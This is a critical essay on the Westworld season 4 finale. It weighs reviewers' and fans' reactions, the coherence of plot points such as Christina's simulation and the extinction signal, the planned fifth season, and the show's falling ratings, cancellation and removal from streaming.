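The A.V. Club's reviewer was more divided, finding the episode thrilling and mostly engaging but thinking that the series was starting to show diminishing returns as it kept going back to the same story. Winter Is Coming's *Westworld season 4 finale is a bleak reset for the series* gave the finale a C+ and called it decent but disappointing after six strong episodes.

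SlashFilm's reviewer was the most hostile, arguing that every finale since the first season's had been a letdown and that this one repeated the series' worst habits. But the reviewer was moved by Caleb's last scenes with his daughter and thought a fifth season could be "truly compelling".

These seven reviews are only a sample, but they don't suggest that critics widely rejected the finale. Three were harder on the seventh episode, "Metanoia", in which host William shoots Maeve and Bernard and seizes the tower. The Escapist and Winter Is Coming both considered the finale an improvement, and SlashFilm called the seventh episode "incredibly frustrating".

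Viewers were divided too. Looper's *Why Westworld Fans Are Divided Over The Season 4 Finale* collected comments from Reddit and Twitter. Some people felt cheated, others admired the bleakness, and one would have been content for the series to end there. These comments don't measure how common each view was.

### Deaths that may not last

One Reddit user complained, "Nobody is really dead in Westworld if the show doesn't want them to be." SlashFilm's reviewer had almost the opposite complaint, that Maeve, Bernard and Stubbs died too quickly and without much point. The complaints are connected, because viewers who have seen characters return many times will treat a sudden death as provisional and may not grieve even when the writers mean it to be final. After Maeve's death, for example, TV Insider's reviewer immediately worked out how Caleb might repair her.

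Under the series' rules, a host can come back if its control unit or a copy survives. Looper points out that William shot straight through Bernard's control unit but missed Maeve's and Hale's. William and Hale look permanently dead because Hale crushed both their control units. The rule is consistent, but viewers have to keep track of which control units were destroyed, and the writers can always reveal another copy.

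Other viewers objected to Dolores's plan to bring people back from memory. If her memories are inaccurate, one wrote, she is only "making a VR game with NPC's for herself to play with" (NPCs, or non-player characters, are a game's background figures). The plot partly supports her plan. The Forge's program had claimed that human minds are simple to write as code, and in season two Ford used Dolores to test how closely Bernard resembled the dead Arnold, whom she remembered well.

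But an accurate copy would not save the person who died, as Caleb's copy understands when he tells Frankie that her father is long dead. The objection also affects Dolores's test, because if her recreated humans turn violent, it will be hard to tell whether humanity has failed or she has remembered it wrongly.

### Maeve, Clementine and other cut stories

Bernard had called Maeve a weapon, and the season reminded viewers that she has unusual powers over other hosts. Yet when she returns, she only fights Hale with her fists, and she is dead an episode later. Winter Is Coming asked what made her more of a weapon than Stubbs. The reviewer also wanted some mention of her attachment to Caleb. That attachment had started the plot, when she used her powers to check on him and revealed both their locations. TV Insider, otherwise favourable, named Maeve as its biggest disappointment.

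The plot partly justifies Maeve's role. She interrupts Hale just before Hale moves into her new, armless body. If Hale had already moved, Bernard's advice to reach with her left hand would have been useless, and host William could have erased the Sublime. Maeve's taunt about Hale's scars may also have made Hale's change of heart easier. But no character explains Maeve's role this way, and another strong fighter could have caused the same delay. The complaint is fair, particularly since Maeve never sees her daughter again.

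Clementine's story is thinner, and SpoilerTV thought it lacked a satisfying ending. She spends most of the season carrying out orders, then gets Hale's permission to leave and goes after the outliers' refuge, although she could presumably settle almost anywhere in an emptying world. She wants to escape Hale's rule and immediately tries to take someone else's home, which is a good idea for a story, but the writers give it only a few minutes. The A.V. Club's reviewer had complained all season about how little Clementine had to do, but enjoyed her fight with Caleb.

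Critics disagreed most about Caleb and Frankie, mainly over whether their scenes were moving. SlashFilm considered their scene in the pharmacy earned, while Winter Is Coming thought the rescue felt forced but found the farewell moving. The A.V. Club's reviewer had found Caleb's story the least engaging of the season and rolled his eyes when father and daughter sang the episode's title song.

### Christina's missing body

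SlashFilm's reviewer asked about the discovery that Christina has no body, "What does it mean? Why does it even matter?" But TV Insider praised the finale for answering the big question about her.

The revelation about Christina was fair, since the writers had left clues, such as the homeless man who looked straight past her. But it means many of her conversations were with herself, which makes her friendship with Maya and her romance with Teddy matter somewhat less. The viewer also has only one episode left to care about her new situation.

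The details of the twist are also unclear. According to TV Insider, everyone Christina dealt with directly was a version of herself or someone she had made up. Winter Is Coming suggests that the people in her simulation had counterparts in the real city, and notes that the homeless man also appears in Hale and William's part of the story. SlashFilm describes the simulation as an exact copy whose inhabitants she created. Some version of Winter Is Coming's account seems necessary, because Christina's orders at Olympiad really do open the door of Caleb's cell. Three attentive reviewers described the twist differently, which suggests that the writers did not explain it well enough.

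The season one revelation about William worked better. Viewers learned that the kind young visitor and the cruel older one were the same man, decades apart, and this made the earlier scenes sadder without making them less real.

### Could one signal cause an extinction?

Hale's rule could plausibly collapse in a day because she had "locked everyone into one system", as Doux Reviews puts it, but that alone does not make the extinction of a species believable.

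An order to kill works only where people can reach one another. It could kill huge numbers in a crowded city, but on islands and isolated farms, a person under the order might soon have nobody left to attack. If 100 million people were under the order and one in 10,000 outlived the fighting, there would be 10,000 survivors. They would be scattered, and many would still be under the order, so they might well die out. The outliers in their refuge have better prospects because they are free of the order and already know how to survive outside the cities. Dolores gives no reason why they could not have children.

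The episode makes this harder to accept by showing so little of the world. Winter Is Coming's main complaint about the season was that viewers are told of an apocalypse but see only one host-controlled city. The Escapist blamed the season's reduced scale, which meant fitting a mass extinction into an hour with a fairly small cast. Distances are also vague. William leaves New York in a truck, switches to a horse, and reaches the Hoover Dam, more than 3,000 kilometres away, at about the same time as Hale in her aircraft.

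Den of Geek defends the ending by arguing that the writers had been open about humanity's approaching end since season three, in which Serac built Rehoboam to postpone it. The extinction therefore didn't come out of nowhere, but the foreshadowing doesn't make its cause more convincing. Rehoboam predicted what people would do if nobody controlled them, whereas in season four they kill because someone is controlling them.

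The season had also encouraged viewers to expect a different ending. In the third episode, Bernard learns of one possible future in which the world isn't destroyed, and he sets out to bring it about. He doesn't admit until the seventh episode that he can save only a small part of the world.

### The verdict on sentient life

In her closing speech, Dolores says "Sentient life on earth has ended". She evidently means that human and host civilisations are finished, and she blames their own violence. The line isn't literally true, since she has just said that some people may live for years. The horse that carried William to the dam is also sentient, in the usual sense of being able to feel.

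The killing is weak evidence for that judgment, since most of the killers were under host William's orders. Hale is more accurate when she says of him, "He's made everyone as insane as himself."

A better argument for Dolores's verdict is that the park, Rehoboam and the tower each gave a few individuals enormous power over everyone else, and each ended in violence. A species that keeps building such systems, and whose machines go on to build more of them, might eventually destroy itself even without a saboteur like William. But this argument counts against Ford, Serac and Hale more than against the people who lived under their systems, few of whom had any say. Caleb is also an exception, because he could have kept control of Rehoboam but told it to delete itself.

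Dolores is not well placed to judge ordinary people, either. She has an unusual amount of experience with humans, but it is badly skewed. For decades, most of the humans she met were rich guests who came to the park to do what they could not do at home. As Christina she dealt with a whole city, but its inhabitants were following her scripts. Lisa Joy sees this past as a qualification, and told TheWrap that Dolores has "seen a lot of human nature", maybe enough to design a game from which some hope could emerge.

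### The fifth season that Joy and Nolan planned

The creators meant to continue the story after Dolores's speech. After the finale aired, Joy told TheWrap that she and Jonathan Nolan had always planned to end the series with the following season, and had worked out the ending while writing the pilot. The story would return to the West with Dolores, who had been "a player in other people's games", writing a game of her own. Joy also meant to resolve an old flash-forward about William.

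Joy answers the charge of repetition with the hope that "with each epicycle, progress is made". GamesRadar+'s *Westworld co-creator reveals plans for a potential season 5* quotes her remarks, which describe cycles of violence, destruction and rebuilding. Humans had control in the first season and Hale in the fourth. Dolores would have it in the fifth, and the question would be whether she could break the cycle.

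There is little progress up to that point. Hale's city is a larger and crueller version of the park, and Dolores's first act in the Sublime is to rebuild the park. Looper's *This Is How Westworld Should Have Ended* argues that the season's set-up deserved something better than "back to the beginning we go". The best evidence for Joy's side is that Hale, who had tried to control everyone, finally gives Dolores a choice without trying to influence it.

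Some fans took Dolores's last line, "Maybe this time we'll set ourselves free", as a hint that she has run the simulation many times and that season one was an earlier attempt, according to Looper's survey of fan reactions. That would make the finale a closed loop that needs no sequel. But Joy told TheWrap that the new game would have "a completely different storyteller in charge" and that it was now Dolores's turn, which doesn't fit the idea that she had been in charge all along.

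The planned season excuses only some of the finale's faults. It could have brought back Maeve, whose control unit survived, shown what became of Frankie, and explained how Dolores's test was supposed to work. But season four had already made the apocalypse look too small and given viewers too little time with the truth about Christina. The planned season might also have explained how Caleb resisted Hale, which TV Insider listed among season four's loose ends. But Hale made hundreds of copies of him over 23 years to find that out, so viewers could reasonably expect an answer before her story ended.

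### Low ratings, cancellation and removal

Each episode of season four drew between 312,000 and 394,000 viewers in the United States when HBO first broadcast it, excluding streaming. Boyle (2026) writes in *10 Years Ago Today* that ratings fell slightly in season two and then halved with each season, leaving season four with less than a quarter of the original audience.

The ending can't have caused that decline, which was almost complete before it aired. The last four episodes averaged about 15 per cent more live viewers than the first four, and the finale, with 391,000, had the second-largest audience of the eight. HBO had renewed the series while earlier seasons were still airing, as TheWrap noted in August 2022, but this time it had not. So HBO's doubts probably began before anyone had reviewed the finale.

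HBO cancelled the series in November. Filming had finished in December 2021, so the writers could not rework the ending when they learned that the season would be the last. SlashFilm's *Westworld Movie Remake In The Works After HBO's Cancellation* attributes the cancellation to the combination of a shrinking audience and high production costs, and adds that reviews had stayed marginally positive.

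A month later, on 12 December, TVLine's *Westworld To Be Pulled From HBO Max* (2022) reported that HBO's own streaming service would drop all four seasons as part of budget cuts at its parent company, Warner Bros. Discovery. The service had already removed less prominent HBO series, such as *Vinyl* and *Camping*, in August. Mendez (2022), in *Why Your Favorite Shows Are Leaving HBO Max*, listed *Westworld* among the shows dropped as a result of the merger that had created the company that year.

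HBO's head, Casey Bloys, later gave a commercial reason for such removals. TVLine's *Why Westworld Was Removed From HBO Max* repeats his comments that a great many people do not want to pay for streaming, and that free services with advertising, such as Tubi and Roku, could introduce the programmes to a new audience. By May 2026, however, viewers could watch *Westworld* only by buying it digitally or on disc, according to TheWrap's *‘Westworld’ Movie in the Works at Warner Bros. From Screenwriter David Koepp*.

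### Hopes of finishing it, and a different film

In April 2024, an interviewer from The Hollywood Reporter asked Nolan whether he still hoped to complete the story. Gizmodo quotes him as replying, "Yes, 100 percent. We're completionists." Evan Rachel Wood had said in January that she too hoped to finish Dolores's story one day, but neither had a production to announce.

Not everyone thinks the series needs another season. In *HBO’s Wildest Sci-Fi Show Could Come Back From the Dead*, Scott calls season four the best in a long time and its ending "somewhat definitive" for the characters and their world. But Scott adds that it did not feel like the end of the story, because the Sublime had only just opened up. Film Stories describes the story as unresolved. Both descriptions are reasonable, because the story of Hale's rule has an ending, whatever its flaws, while Dolores's story stops just as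 she gains control of a world for the first time.

The *Westworld* remake now in development is unlikely to continue her story. According to TVLine, it will reportedly draw more on Crichton's 1973 film than on the HBO series. TheWrap reported in May 2026 that David Koepp, who co-wrote the film of Crichton's *Jurassic Park*, was writing the remake for Warner Bros. The trade site Deadline had said that a big-name director was interested, but TheWrap contradicted this.

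Around the series' tenth anniversary in October 2026, reviewers traced its problems to well before the finale. Boyle dates the decline to early in season two, when the plot became too convoluted and viewers started to leave. Walton (2026), in *HBO's Remake of a Classic Sci-Fi Film Turns 10*, praises the first season for bringing all its mysteries together in a single story, which Walton thinks the series never managed again. Some of the ending's poor reputation therefore probably comes from disappointment with the three seasons after the first.
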